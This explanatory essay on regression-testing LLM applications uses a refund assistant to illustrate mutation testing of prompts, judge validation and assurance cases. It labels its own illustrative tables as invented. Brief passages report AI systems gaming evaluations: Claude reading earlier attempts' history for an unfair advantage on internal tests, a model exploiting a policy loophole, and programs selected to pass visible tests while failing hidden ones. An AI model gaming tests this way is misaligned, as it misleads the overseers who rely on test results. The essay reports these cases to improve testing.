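### Remedies and what they cost

Comparing replies with a reference answer catches errors that arise by any of the five routes, as long as the reference is right. The main drawback is false alarms. If the shop had 20 cases between day 31 and day 60 and its judge failed 15% of good answers, as in the legal study, about three correct replies would fail in every run, and someone would have to read them. The false alarm rate should be lower for a simple refund decision than for a legal explanation.

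Word overlap would be a poor substitute for the judge. In the legal study, with the right documents supplied, a small Qwen model's answers shared more wording with the official replies than GPT-4o's did, but the judge marked 18% of Qwen's answers correct, compared with 59% of GPT-4o's.

References also become outdated. If the shop had written its test cases when the limit was 60 days and never revised them, they would now fail correct refusals and pass the wrongful refunds that follow the deletion. Each reference needs a link to the policy it came from, so that someone reviews it when the policy changes. References cover only the questions in the test suite, so they can't be used to check live conversations.

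When a case has a definite result, an expert can write it down instead of a reference reply. An immigration solicitor wrote the expected outcomes for Simpson and colleagues' tests on British citizenship. A member of the team who is not a lawyer wrote those for construction insurance, and no insurance specialist has checked them. For the 20 harder insurance cases, the team wrote a reason for each expected outcome before running any system, which makes it more difficult to adjust the outcome to fit a system's output.

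The shop's manager could do this in an afternoon. The most useful cases lie on either side of a limit, so the list should include days 30, 31, 60 and 61. Opus 4.7 made its other mistake on the harder insurance cases near such a limit, on a £499 million project where a rule began at £500 million. Expert time becomes a serious cost when the rules are long or the experts disagree.

Testers can also check the documents directly. AuditKIT has seven checks for this purpose that use ordinary code instead of a judge:

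| Check | What it requires | What the team has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Date | No retrieved document was out of date for this case | A dated record of every document version, and the date of the case |
| Access | The user had permission to see every retrieved document | The same record with permissions, and the user's identity |
| Completeness (two checks) | The retriever found enough documents to settle the case, and they reached the final prompt | A list of the documents that each case needs, and a log of the run |
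| Citations | The cited passages exist and support the answer | The right citations for each case |
| Numbers | The figures in the answer are right | The right answer |
| Declining | The assistant declines if the documents can't settle the question, and only then | A label saying whether they can |

The completeness checks would catch the missing page about engraved goods and a trimmed prompt that has lost the current policy. If the necessary information is missing, a check returns "unknown" instead of a pass or a fail.

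These checks cost almost nothing to run, but preparing the information for them can take a lot of work. Somebody has to decide which documents settle each case and revise the list when the documents change. Even simple checks can mark correct answers wrong. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, a separate number check compared only the first figure in an answer with the first in the reference, so it would mark "$26.97 billion" wrong when the reference was "26,974 million". Their case studies are small and illustrate what the library reports, so they don't show how many faults the document checks would catch in practice.

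The date check detects the cause of the shop's problem, if somebody has recorded when the current policy replaced the old one. It would not detect the deletion of the fifth rule, because the retriever was already returning the old policy before the engineer edited the prompt, so the check would fail both before and after the change. But the failure would give the shop a reason to remove the old policy from its document store, and the assistant would then no longer need the fifth rule to find the right limit.

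## Planting known faults to measure what the tests catch

The shop could write every check described so far and still not know whether its suite would detect a lost rule. The most direct way to find out is to remove a rule on purpose and run the suite.

Software engineers call this mutation testing. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024), in *MILE*, date it to the 1970s. A tool makes many copies of a program and plants one small fault in each, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It then runs the existing tests on every copy. A test catches the fault if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered copy. The result is the mutation score:

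mutation score = planted faults that the suite catches / planted faults that change the program's behaviour.

Some researchers divide the number of faults caught by the total number planted, as *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does when describing the traditional method. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) leaves out planted faults that don't change the program's behaviour, because no test could catch them.

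An ablation uses the same kind of edit to measure the prompt instead of the tests. Anthropic, for example, removed lines from Claude Code's prompt one at a time and relied on its evaluations to measure the effect of each one. If the results stay the same after a line is removed, either the line has no effect or the tests can't detect its effect, and the suite alone can't show which. Mutation testing measures the tests by editing a line that is known to matter.

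### Planting faults in a prompt

Traditionally, a planted fault counts as caught if some output differs from the original program's. In a language model application, every planted fault would meet that criterion, because the wording varies even without a fault. A fault should therefore count as caught only if it makes a check fail more often than the check fails on the unaltered application.

Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, adapted mutation testing to system prompts. The procedure below follows Rehan's, with repeated runs and a record of the failing check added:

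1. Run the suite several times on the unaltered assistant, and repair or set aside any case that fails.
2. Make copies of the assistant with one fault in each. Typical edits are to delete a rule, weaken "must" to "may", change a threshold or remove an exception.
3. Send each copy some inputs written to trigger its fault, and compare the replies with the original's. For the deleted fifth rule, these would be requests from customers on day 45. Keep these inputs separate from the suite, so that they don't count towards its score.
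4. Run the suite several times on each copy whose behaviour changed, since the assistant may break the rule only occasionally.
5. Record which check failed and how often.

Rehan recommends planting faults that a careless developer could plausibly introduce and that would cause real harm. The shop might plant six. The numbers in this table are invented to show what the results could look like:

| Planted fault | Targeted inputs on which the rule broke (of 20) | Suite runs that failed (of 10) | Check that failed |
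|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – |
| Delete the fifth rule (later policy governs) | 8 | 6 | Limit on reply length |
| Delete the first rule (final-sale goods) | 6 | 3 | Refund tool not called |
| Weaken the third rule to "may ask for the order number" | 11 | 10 | Reply contains "order number" |
| Raise the fourth rule's threshold from $500 to $5,000 | 20 | 10 | Refund tool not called above $500 |
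| Remove the page that excludes engraved goods | 20 | 0 | – |
| Weaken the second rule to "may refuse" late requests | 0 | 0 | – |

Five of the six faults changed the assistant's behaviour, and the suite failed at least once on four of those, so the mutation score is 80%. This score overstates how well the suite detects faults. Without the fifth rule, the assistant sometimes quotes both policies and exceeds the length limit. An engineer who saw the length failure might ask for shorter replies and release the wrongful refunds anyway. The suite also caught the loss of the first rule in only three runs out of ten, so a team that runs it once per release would probably miss it. If we count only failures of a check on the altered rule, a single run catches 46% of the five faults on average.

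The table also shows that the shop needs a test case in which a customer wants to return an engraved bracelet on day 10, and a check on the refund decision for customers on day 45. Each should pass on the unaltered assistant and fail on the copy with the corresponding fault.

In Rehan's experiments, a coding agent planted faults based on a list of failures, such as acting without verifying the customer's identity, with up to five attempts at each. It produced a working fault for 87% of the list, and the test suites caught 86% to 100% of these faults. Rehan counts a fault as caught if at least one test fails, which can inflate the score when the output is random. If each of 100 tests failed 1% of the time on an unaltered agent, 63% of suite runs would include a failure. Rehan recommends rerunning each test 10 to 50 times in production but did not do so in the experiments. Another agent wrote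 the tests from a specification that included the list of failures, so the tests may have been aimed at those failures.

Easy faults inflate the score too. Almost any suite would fail if the shop deleted the whole system prompt. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* defines a fault's difficulty as the share of tests that do not trigger it. If four of a suite's 200 cases depend on the fifth rule, deleting that rule has a difficulty of at least 0.98. A shop that reports a mutation score should also report the difficulty of its faults.

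### What happens when a rule is deleted

A deleted rule may change less than expected, or change behaviour that has no obvious connection with it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, found signs of both. They asked language models to write network software from a specification and then attacked the resulting programs. One program had to reassemble messages that arrive in fragments, and its specification contained seven security rules. The researchers deleted either the rule to discard messages with overlapping fragments or the rule that the first fragment must contain a complete header. Fourteen models wrote up to three programs from each version:

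| Attacks that succeeded | Full specification | Overlap rule deleted | Header rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping fragments | 0 of 84 | 4 of 76 | 2 of 78 |
| Incomplete header | 3 of 42 | 6 of 39 | 6 of 39 |
| The other six attacks | 6 of 252 | 11 of 234 | 10 of 234 |
| All nine attacks | 9 of 378 (2%) | 21 of 349 (6%) | 18 of 351 (5%) |

The programs blocked 95% of the attacks that the overlap rule was meant to stop, even without the rule. The models may have known the rule already, since all 13 that answered a general question about fragment security mentioned it. They also received a separate note on security properties, which may still have included the rule.

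Surprisingly, deleting either rule also seemed to weaken the programs against unrelated attacks. The evidence is weak because the overall *p*-values were 0.015 and 0.076, and neither is significant after correcting for the roughly ten tests in these experiments. Li and colleagues call the result an observation rather than a confirmed effect. Attacks on the same program are also not independent, so a few bad programs could account for much of the apparent effect. If the effect is real, a team that removes a line from a prompt should rerun the whole test suite, including the cases for other rules.

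Adding a rule had a much clearer effect. One defence for software that looks up internet addresses is to randomise the capital letters in each query and reject any reply that does not repeat them exactly. Thirteen of 14 models listed this defence when asked what checks such software needs, but none of the 42 programs they wrote included it. When Li and colleagues added it to the specification, the attack it is meant to stop succeeded against 13 of 38 programs instead of all 42. The success rate of an attack on a different check stayed at 24%. A model's ability to list a rule is therefore not enough reason for a shop to delete it.

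An application can also lose a rule while running, without any edit to its prompt. When a conversation fills the space available to a model, many agents replace it with a summary, a process called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The first message gave them three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two, even though the instructions for writing summaries said to keep constraints.

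The omissions had little measurable effect on behaviour. Salle and colleagues looked at what the agents did between each summary and the next, excluding runs that had already broken a rule before the first one. Agents broke a rule that the summary had dropped in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and one that it had kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). All 26 violations were of the ban on using the internet, which agents broke in 1.8% of cases when the summary had dropped it and 0.9% when the summary had kept it.

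In 44 real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 kept ones (19%), a difference that could be due to chance. Another 24 dropped instructions never became relevant. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing an instruction, because some models drop far more instructions than others and may behave differently in other ways.

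The refund assistant's rules would have survived this kind of compaction, because the agent program kept the system prompt and replaced only the conversation. A limit that a staff member stated during the conversation could have been lost.

### Faults that change nothing observable

Removing an instruction to plant a fault may have no visible effect because the model would behave the same way without it, another line of the prompt repeats it, or the situation it covers never arises. Su and colleagues' experiment, described below, included a change to the recorded software versions that moved every scorer's acceptance rate by at most half a point, and it is not an error for a test suite to pass after such a change.

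Leaving these faults out of the score is reasonable only if the tester is sure they have no effect. In the invented table, the weakened second rule produced no violations in 20 attempts. The true violation rate could still be as high as 14%, because a fault with that rate would produce no violations in about 5% of 20-attempt trials. Excluding active faults by mistake can inflate the score. If a suite catches 80 of 100 active faults and the tester excludes 10 of the 20 it missed, the score rises from 80% to 89%.

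The shop should keep its inactive faults and test them again when it changes models. "May refuse" might have the same effect as "must refuse" on the current model but not on its replacement.

### Changing one component at a time

Su and colleagues, who proved the bound on what output checks can detect, also tested changes beyond the prompt in an experiment called DIB-Bench. They built small systems around open models and changed one of six components at a time: the model, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the retrieval material, the recorded software versions, or the code that edits the model's output. The unaltered version and the six altered ones each answered 120 invented tasks in each of nine runs, which gave 7,560 scored examples.

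The researchers scored the outputs with fixed rules and with two judges, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They report that stronger evaluators accept more outputs from altered systems, because average acceptance rose from 88.6% for the rules to 89.3% for Qwen and 94.1% for GPT-5-nano. But a more lenient scorer accepts more outputs from any system. Subtracting each scorer's acceptance of the altered system from its acceptance of the unaltered one gives a fairer comparison:

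| | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered system accepted | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Altered systems accepted, average | 88.6% | 89.3% | 94.1% |
| **Average drop, in points** | **9.0** | **10.6** | **5.6** |
| Drop for a changed model | 2.4 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Drop for a changed system prompt | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Drop for changed tool definitions | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Drop for changed retrieval material | 8.6 | 12.2 | 5.1 |
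| Drop for changed software versions | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drop for changed output editing | 35.7 | 37.6 | 22.3 |

The drops don't follow the order of strength, since Qwen's acceptance fell more than the rules' did. GPT-5-nano was still the least sensitive of the three, but it is a small model, and the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Two judges from different companies are too few to show that stronger judges detect less.

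The 94.1% is not a false-pass rate, because accepting an output from an altered system isn't necessarily an error either. Many of these outputs were as good as the originals, and in one pair of models the replacement scored 100% against the original's 92.8%.

The breakdown by task is more useful because acceptance under the fixed rules stayed near 100% on most tasks and fell on those that tested the changed behaviour. For example, changing the tool definitions lowered acceptance to 64% on tasks about choosing a tool, and changing the output editing lowered it to 0% on tasks about keeping secrets. This supports the earlier advice to write cases for each rule.

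A fixed pass mark worked poorly for these scores. Under the ordinary rules, five of the six altered systems passed at 80%. Under stricter rules with a 90% pass mark, all six failed, but so did the unaltered system, which scored 85.4%. Comparing each version with its predecessor works better. The change to the retrieval material lowered the score under the ordinary rules by 8.6 points, or about ten extra failures in 120 tasks, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The changed system prompt caused only about three extra failures.

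Asking a judge whether an output looked as if it came from an altered system did not work. GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0% of outputs from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from the system with a changed prompt.

### Configuration hashes

The hash comparison introduced earlier does not require any outputs. When a team tests a release, it records the hashes of its prompt, policy documents, tool definitions and code, and later compares them with those of the running system. In DIB-Bench, this comparison flagged all six altered systems, identified the changed component each time and never flagged the unaltered system.

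The six changes were all to components on the recorded list, so the perfect score mostly reflects the design of the experiment. Su and colleagues also tested four changes that show the method's limits, using 120 tasks for each:

| Change | On the recorded list? | Flagged? | Outputs or decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | No | No | 33.3% |
| Instruction added through the chat template | No | No | 77.5% |
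| System prompt reworded | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| Minor software update | Yes | Yes | 0% |

The chat template is the code that arranges messages in the format a model expects. The comparison detects changes only to components on the list, and it also flags harmless changes.

The shop can use a changed hash to trigger its test suite automatically and to narrow the search when a test fails. But a shop that rents its model can't hash it, because the model is on the provider's servers, and recording the model's name would not reveal an unannounced update.

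### Planting faults to test the checks

Testers can also write bad outputs directly and see whether the checks reject them. This takes less work than altering the application, and it lets testers tell whether a fault was missed because a check is weak or because no test case triggers it.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) wrote sixteen faulty programs to validate a test suite before relying on it. The suite caught fifteen. The one it missed sorted the user's original list, which it should have left unchanged. The suite had a test for this, but the test's list was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing. Testing the fifth rule with a customer on day 10 would miss a fault for the same reason.

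Gozel also traced each check to a sentence in the specification to find any that were unjustified. Two checks enforced requirements that were not in the specification. Planting faults would not reveal such checks, because a check can reject every bad program and still reject good ones. The shop should therefore test its checks on acceptable replies as well as bad ones.

Li and colleagues used a more exact method, writing secure reference programs in which they could switch off each security check separately. Every attack in their suite had to fail against the complete program and succeed when they switched off the one check it targeted. The shop could do the same with pairs of replies, one correct and one that breaks a single rule.

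Recorded incidents provide another source of test cases. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool that records an agent's run and replays it later, taking some steps from the recording and running others with the current code. They built six incidents, including one in which the refund amount had come from the order number, and added a safeguard to each. They then planted 192 small faults in the repaired code:

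- The replay tests caught 51 faults.
- They missed 31 that changed only details the tests ignored on purpose, such as a status label, while still blocking the unsafe action.
- No test could have caught the other 110 using these recordings, because the faults did not affect what happened on the recorded input.

The tests therefore caught 27% of all the faults, 62% of those that changed behaviour on the recorded input, and every fault that allowed the recorded unsafe action. A mutation score needs a stated denominator because it depends on which faults are counted. The 110 undetectable faults included changes from "more than" to "at least" in a limit that the recorded amount far exceeded. Catching those requires an input exactly at the limit, such as a refund request on day 30.

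A simpler replay, which took every step from the recording, caught none of the 192 faults because it never ran the altered code. Replaying the model's recorded replies would likewise miss the loss of the fifth rule. Chawla and Koul's benchmark is also small. It used a simple script in place of the model, so the results concern faults in tool code.

*FBI* (2024), by Doddapaneni and colleagues, tested judges in a similar way, by inserting known flaws into answers and checking whether the judges detected them. *MAWILE* (2026), by Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, extended the method to edits of the judge's prompt, its rubric, the question and the answer. Each edit has a predicted effect on the verdict. For instance, reordering the rubric should not change it, but inserting a factual error into the answer should make it worse. A separate model checks that each edit has the intended effect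 on quality, and the tool reruns the judge on unaltered items to measure how much its verdicts ordinarily vary.

On school mathematics problems, the judges were much better at grading ordinary answers than at detecting planted flaws:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Flaws detected, written by Qwen 3.8 Max | Flaws detected, written by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 41.1% | 54.9% |
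| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 48.6% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

DeepSeek's detection rate differed by 19 points depending on which model wrote the flaws, so these rates depend on the flaws as well as the judges. Some misses may also be reasonable. In a trial on general conversations, DeepSeek detected none of the planted formatting errors, but a judge asked about an answer's quality might rightly disregard its format.

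In that trial, reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of DeepSeek's verdicts, compared with 4.0% when the judge was rerun with nothing altered. A shop that reorders its judge's rubric between releases could mistake the changed verdicts for a regression in the assistant. Hassell and colleagues warn that a judge that passes their tests is reliable only under the conditions tested, and that a stable verdict can still be wrong.

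### How planted faults differ from real ones

Planted faults must resemble real regressions for a mutation score to estimate how many real regressions a test suite would catch. Ma, Zhang and colleagues said their planted faults were not meant to simulate human mistakes.

Deletions are easy to plant, but developers in Tafreshipour and colleagues' data added instructions far more often than they removed them, and additions can weaken existing rules. The shop should therefore plant additions too, for example by adding five lines about tone and delivery times and then checking whether the refund rules still hold. Wei and colleagues group their planted faults by type and average the number of types each test case exposes, which keeps many similar faults from dominating the score.

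Most planted faults are also single changes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI blamed some of their regressions on combinations of changes. Planting faults in pairs could reveal such interactions, but 20 faults make 190 pairs, so a team can realistically test only a sample.

Testers can only plant faults they think of. A tester who doesn't know that the old policy is still in the document store will not plant a fault that depends on it. For the same reason, the tester may not write a test case for day 45, so the suite can catch 100% of the planted faults and still miss the regression.

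The most serious difference is that developers have often edited a prompt until it passes the suite, which removes the real faults the suite can detect and leaves the others. Rehan's results are consistent with this. After Rehan changed the specifications, a coding agent revised each prompt until it passed all the visible tests. On average, the successful prompts passed only 78% of the hidden tests, although the visible suites caught at least 86% of the planted faults. A coding agent also wrote the hidden tests, so some of them may have been wrong.

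Gozel's main experiment shows how strong this selection can be. A model wrote programs in batches of eight, and the best two from each batch guided the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge. On a task to merge overlapping ranges of numbers, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden test suite. They wrongly merged ranges such as 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. No visible test had an input that exposed this mistake, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. Two of the four tasks showed no such gap because the model wrote correct programs from the start.

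The shop can reduce these problems by having someone who has not seen the tests plant the faults, and by reintroducing regressions that have reached customers. Those regressions are realistic, and any that passed the suite at the time are known to be hard to detect. To measure how well the suite catches new faults, the shop should use a fresh set each time, because it will have added tests for the faults the suite missed before.

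## What a passing test suite justifies

Suppose the engineer runs the suite on the shortened prompt, every test passes, and the shop releases the new version. The result covers only a few hundred runs on a test server. The shop needs further assumptions to conclude that the assistant still refuses customers who ask for a refund after 30 days.

### From a pass to a claim about the product

Engineers who build safety-critical systems set out such premises in an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, analyse the argument from testing. It needs a sound way of judging outcomes, a sound test procedure, and evidence that the tested software is the software in use. For a rule in a language model application, we can break it down into five premises:

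| Premise | Evidence that supports it | Finding that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The suite has rule-relevant cases | A list of cases whose right answer depends on the rule | Every customer in the suite writes on day 10 |
| The check can fail when the assistant breaks the rule | The check fails on a planted fault or a known bad reply | The check passes a wrongful refund |
| There were enough runs | A low calculated chance of missing a loss | The assistant breaks the rule too rarely for the suite to show it |
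| The tested build is the shipped build | Matching configuration hashes and a recent rerun | The provider updates the model after the test |
| Test inputs resemble real use | A comparison with real conversations | Customers raise refunds late in long conversations, and no test does |

The findings in the last column undercut the argument, meaning that the rule may still hold but the pass is no longer a good reason to believe it. A wrongful refund to a real customer on day 45, however, directly contradicts the conclusion. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as the absence of doubt and says it grows as engineers eliminate specific doubts. Testing more requests from day 10 does not eliminate any doubts about late refunds.

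Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they discuss is

(P(pass | rule holds) − P(pass | rule lost)) / (P(pass | rule holds) + P(pass | rule lost)).

The score is 0 when a pass is equally likely with or without the rule, and 1 when a pass is impossible without it. This example uses the earlier figures for the loss of the fifth rule, and assumes that the check catches half of the violations and that an intact assistant always passes. Three test suites can then all report that everything passed and still have different scores: 0.38 for 200 random requests, 0.98 for 20 cases written for the rule, and 0 if all the requests come from day 10.

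Retries can undermine the third premise. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if testers ignore its failures, so the evidence should be *N* successes in a row with no other failures. Teams that test language models have a reason to retry, since some failures are harmless variation. But suppose the shop allows each of its 20 cases three attempts and counts any success as a pass. With a perfect check, an assistant that breaks the rule on 40% of runs then passes the whole suite 27% of the time, compared with 0.004% without retries.

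The fourth premise can become false without any action by the shop. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on their construction insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt, test code and model name. A later change could lower accuracy. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, ties each verdict to a version of the thing tested, a version of the checker and a particular test environment. Data left in the environment by earlier runs can affect the results. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of earlier attempts. At the shop, an order still marked "refund refused" from the last run could lead the model to the right answer in the next run.

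To meet the fifth premise, written cases should resemble real requests in wording and length, but they needn't occur in the same proportions. Random requests can be used to estimate the overall failure rate. If 200 of them pass a perfect check, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of requests fail. That result doesn't rule out the loss of the fifth rule, which affects only 0.8% of requests. Written cases provide evidence of whether the application follows the rule, but little evidence of how often customers will meet a failure.

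If the shop is 95% sure of each premise and the premises are independent, it is only 77% sure that all five are true. Running far more tests could make the third premise almost certain, but that would raise the figure only to 81%. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on most such judgments, but this example shows why extra tests can't make up for doubts about the other premises.

A narrower claim needs less support. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these can support narrow claims about how such systems behave, but not broad ones. They also recommend stating when evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to the shop's refund assistant. The shop can't show that the assistant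 "follows the refund policy", but it might be able to show that this build, with this model, refused all 20 late requests in each of ten runs. It could then treat that result as valid for a week or until something changes.

### A record for each rule

The shop can keep such claims in a table with one row per rule. This one continues the invented results from the planted faults, after the shop has added 20 cases and a check on the decision for the fifth rule:

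| Rule | Cases that depend on it | Check | Planted fault that the check caught | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No refunds on final-sale goods | 1 | Refund tool not called | Rule deleted (3 of 10 runs) | A single run would probably miss the loss |
| 2. No refunds after 30 days | 12, all after day 60 | Refund tool not called | None, because "may refuse" changed no replies | No planted fault has yet broken this rule |
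| 3. Ask for the order number first | 15 | Reply contains "order number" | "May ask" (10 of 10 runs) | Passes "No order number needed" |
| 4. Pass claims above $500 to a person | 8 | Refund tool not called above $500 | Threshold raised to $5,000 (10 of 10 runs) | Does not confirm that the claim reaches staff |
| 5. The later policy governs | 20, from day 31 to day 60 | Decision is "refuse" and refund tool not called | Rule deleted (10 of 10 runs) | Covers only the conflict over the refund limit |

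An average pass rate would hide most of this. If the suite has 200 cases and the assistant loses the fifth rule, about eight cases fail and the pass rate falls to 96%. If it also loses the first rule, the rate is still about 95.5%, so a shop with a 95% pass mark would release the assistant with both rules missing. Adding 200 easy requests from day 10 would raise the 96% to 98% without improving the assistant.

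Managers often want one number anyway. *AI Evals*, a guide by Husain and Shankar based on questions from engineers they have taught, suggests reporting the share of cases that pass every check, with a breakdown by check underneath. It also suggests a separate figure for checks whose failure should block a release. That group would include the refund rules but probably not a limit on reply length.

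The five rows might not cover everything. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an item-by-item argument needs evidence that the list of items is complete. The shop took its list from the system prompt, so there is no row for the exclusion of engraved goods, which appears only in a policy document.

The shop may decide to leave some gaps open. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning behind each doubt, the assumption it depends on and its likely impact, especially when a team dismisses the doubt. For example, the shop might accept one test case for the first rule because it sells few final-sale goods. If it records that reason, somebody planning a clearance sale might notice that it no longer applies.

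### Validating a judge against human labels

When a row relies on a judge, the evidence that the check can fail has to include a comparison with human verdicts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool built for this purpose. A model proposes criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, as code or grading prompts, while the user marks sample outputs good or bad. EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks, then reports what share of the bad outputs and what share of the good outputs they reject.

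Husain and Shankar's guide describes a more demanding procedure for each kind of failure:

1. An expert labels 100 to 200 outputs as pass or fail.
2. The team sets aside 10–20% as examples for the judge's prompt. It splits the rest about equally into a development set and a test set, each with 30 to 50 good outputs and as many bad ones where possible.
3. The team revises the judge until it does well on the development set.
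4. It then measures the judge on the test set, reporting separately the share of bad outputs that it catches and the share of good outputs that it passes.

The separate test set matters because each revision fits the judge more closely to the development examples. Even a separate test set with 30 to 50 bad outputs gives only an approximate detection rate.

Ordinary traffic rarely contains enough bad outputs to measure the detection rate reliably. In an example from Jarmak, a sample of 100 outputs includes only two defects, so missing one changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. The shop can get more bad replies from its planted faults, but it must reweight the results before using them to describe live traffic.

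Overall agreement can hide missed faults, as it did with the judges of feedback on student programs. In another of Jarmak's examples, a judge and a person each pass 90 of 100 outputs and give the same verdict on 90, but they would agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.44. The judge catches five of the ten outputs that the person failed.

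Even a judge that tracks human scores well can give the wrong answer about a change. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example with two system prompts and 60 test items. The judge scored the new prompt 0.08 points lower out of 25, effectively a tie. A person scored 15 random outputs from each prompt without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the judge's scores agreed closely with theirs (intraclass correlation 0.83). But the judge had a length-related bias that affected the two prompts differently, and after a correction based on the human scores, the new prompt scored higher. A similar bias could also hide a regression, which is another reason to label replies from every release without showing the labeller which release each came from. Fiedler also recommends stating whether the team reused one set of error rates for both versions, and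 which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers.

Human labels can shift too. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners using EvalGen refine their criteria as they graded, sometimes going back to change earlier grades. They call this criteria drift. Drift would matter less for a refund limit than for politeness, but either way, a team that changes its criteria has to relabel the old examples before comparing releases.

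### Choosing between kinds of check

Anthropic's 2026 guidance on testing agents recommends code checks wherever they can do the job, model judges where they can't, and people to validate the results. Husain and Shankar also recommend starting with code, and add that a simple code check may need only a few passing and failing examples, with no human labels. The main objection to code checks is that they can be too rigid. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author did not expect. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. A shop might not want its assistant to find loopholes in its refund policy, so the policy's owner has to decide what counts as success.

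Code can also enforce a rule instead of testing it. Richard and colleagues include constraints enforced at runtime among the narrower claims a team may be able to support. If the refund tool rejects every order more than 30 days old, the assistant can't issue a late refund through it, regardless of the prompt, though it could still promise one in its reply.

Anthropic favours giving judges detailed rubrics, using a separate judge for each quality, and allowing a judge to answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Husain and Shankar also want narrow judges, but they advise teams to read outputs before writing a detailed rubric, because reviewers who work through a checklist tend to overlook problems that are not on it.

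Simpson and colleagues relied on expected outcomes, which a solicitor wrote for their citizenship cases. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Husain and Shankar usually prefer to give one expert the final say, because a group can get stuck in disagreements. The shop can combine these two approaches. If the manager and a colleague give different answers about an order placed 31 days ago and delivered 28 days ago, the policy is unclear, and the manager can settle it before anyone blames the assistant.

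Husain and Shankar put the most weight on people regularly reading outputs. They suggest spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, and report that analysing errors and evaluating outputs took 60–80% of development time on their own projects. Reading can reveal faults that nobody thought to test, as it did for the owner of the personal assistant with 22 silent failures. But it is likely to miss rare faults. Without the fifth rule, 0.8% of random requests lead to a wrongful refund, so someone who reads 50 of them has a 33% chance of seeing one, and has to know the policy to recognise it. Selecting conversations by purchase date would work much better for this rule, and adding some random ones would help find other problems.

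Richard and colleagues recommend staged release and monitoring because some evidence is only available from a system in use. Anthropic also recommends monitoring, but notes that it reveals problems only after they have reached users, and that live traffic comes without known right answers. A shadow deployment keeps problems from reaching users because the assistant runs alongside staff and the shop records its decisions without acting on them. About 1,000 real requests would include 20 between day 31 and day 60, as many as the shop wrote by hand. The staff's decisions would provide answers to compare with the assistant's.

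The sources disagree most about checks that always pass. Anthropic wants regression tests to pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any fall signals a fault. Husain and Shankar say that a check that always passes provides little information, and that teams should run it less often or retire it. They make exceptions for cheap code checks, which can run on every change, and for serious failures, where even an expensive judge should run before each release. The shop's check on the fifth rule passes every time until someone deletes the rule, so following their advice without these exceptions would be risky. With the exceptions, both sides would keep the check.

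Anthropic recommends writing tests before building a feature, but Husain and Shankar generally do not, because teams can't predict how a model will fail and may waste effort on imagined errors. They make an exception for constraints with a clear definition of success, such as never mentioning competitors. The refund limit is that kind of constraint.

The choice often depends on how much work each design takes. Five judges, one for each of the shop's rules, would need 500 to 1,000 labels, or 8 to 17 hours of an expert's time at a minute each, plus regular maintenance. Code can check most of these rules with far less work, which leaves the expert more time to read conversations. Neither guide reports an experiment comparing these designs. Both draw on their authors' experience, and Anthropic sells models while Husain and Shankar sell a course on evaluation.

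### A framework for regulated software

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* combines most of these methods for fields such as healthcare. It groups risks into six categories:

- factual errors
- harmful or out-of-scope advice
- privacy and security failures
- bias
- instability after changes
- deliberate misuse

It then assigns tests for each to one of three layers: input and output filtering, prompt construction and document retrieval, or the surrounding application. Experts write reference answers, a frozen suite runs after changes, and high-risk features go through a shadow deployment.

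Nobody has yet shown that the framework reduces failures. According to the paper, the framework has not been evaluated empirically across several organisations or uses, and it sets no thresholds for passing. The paper's case study of a help assistant in clinical research software gives only examples of possible failures and suitable tests, with no results. The paper is therefore more useful as a checklist than as evidence that the methods work.

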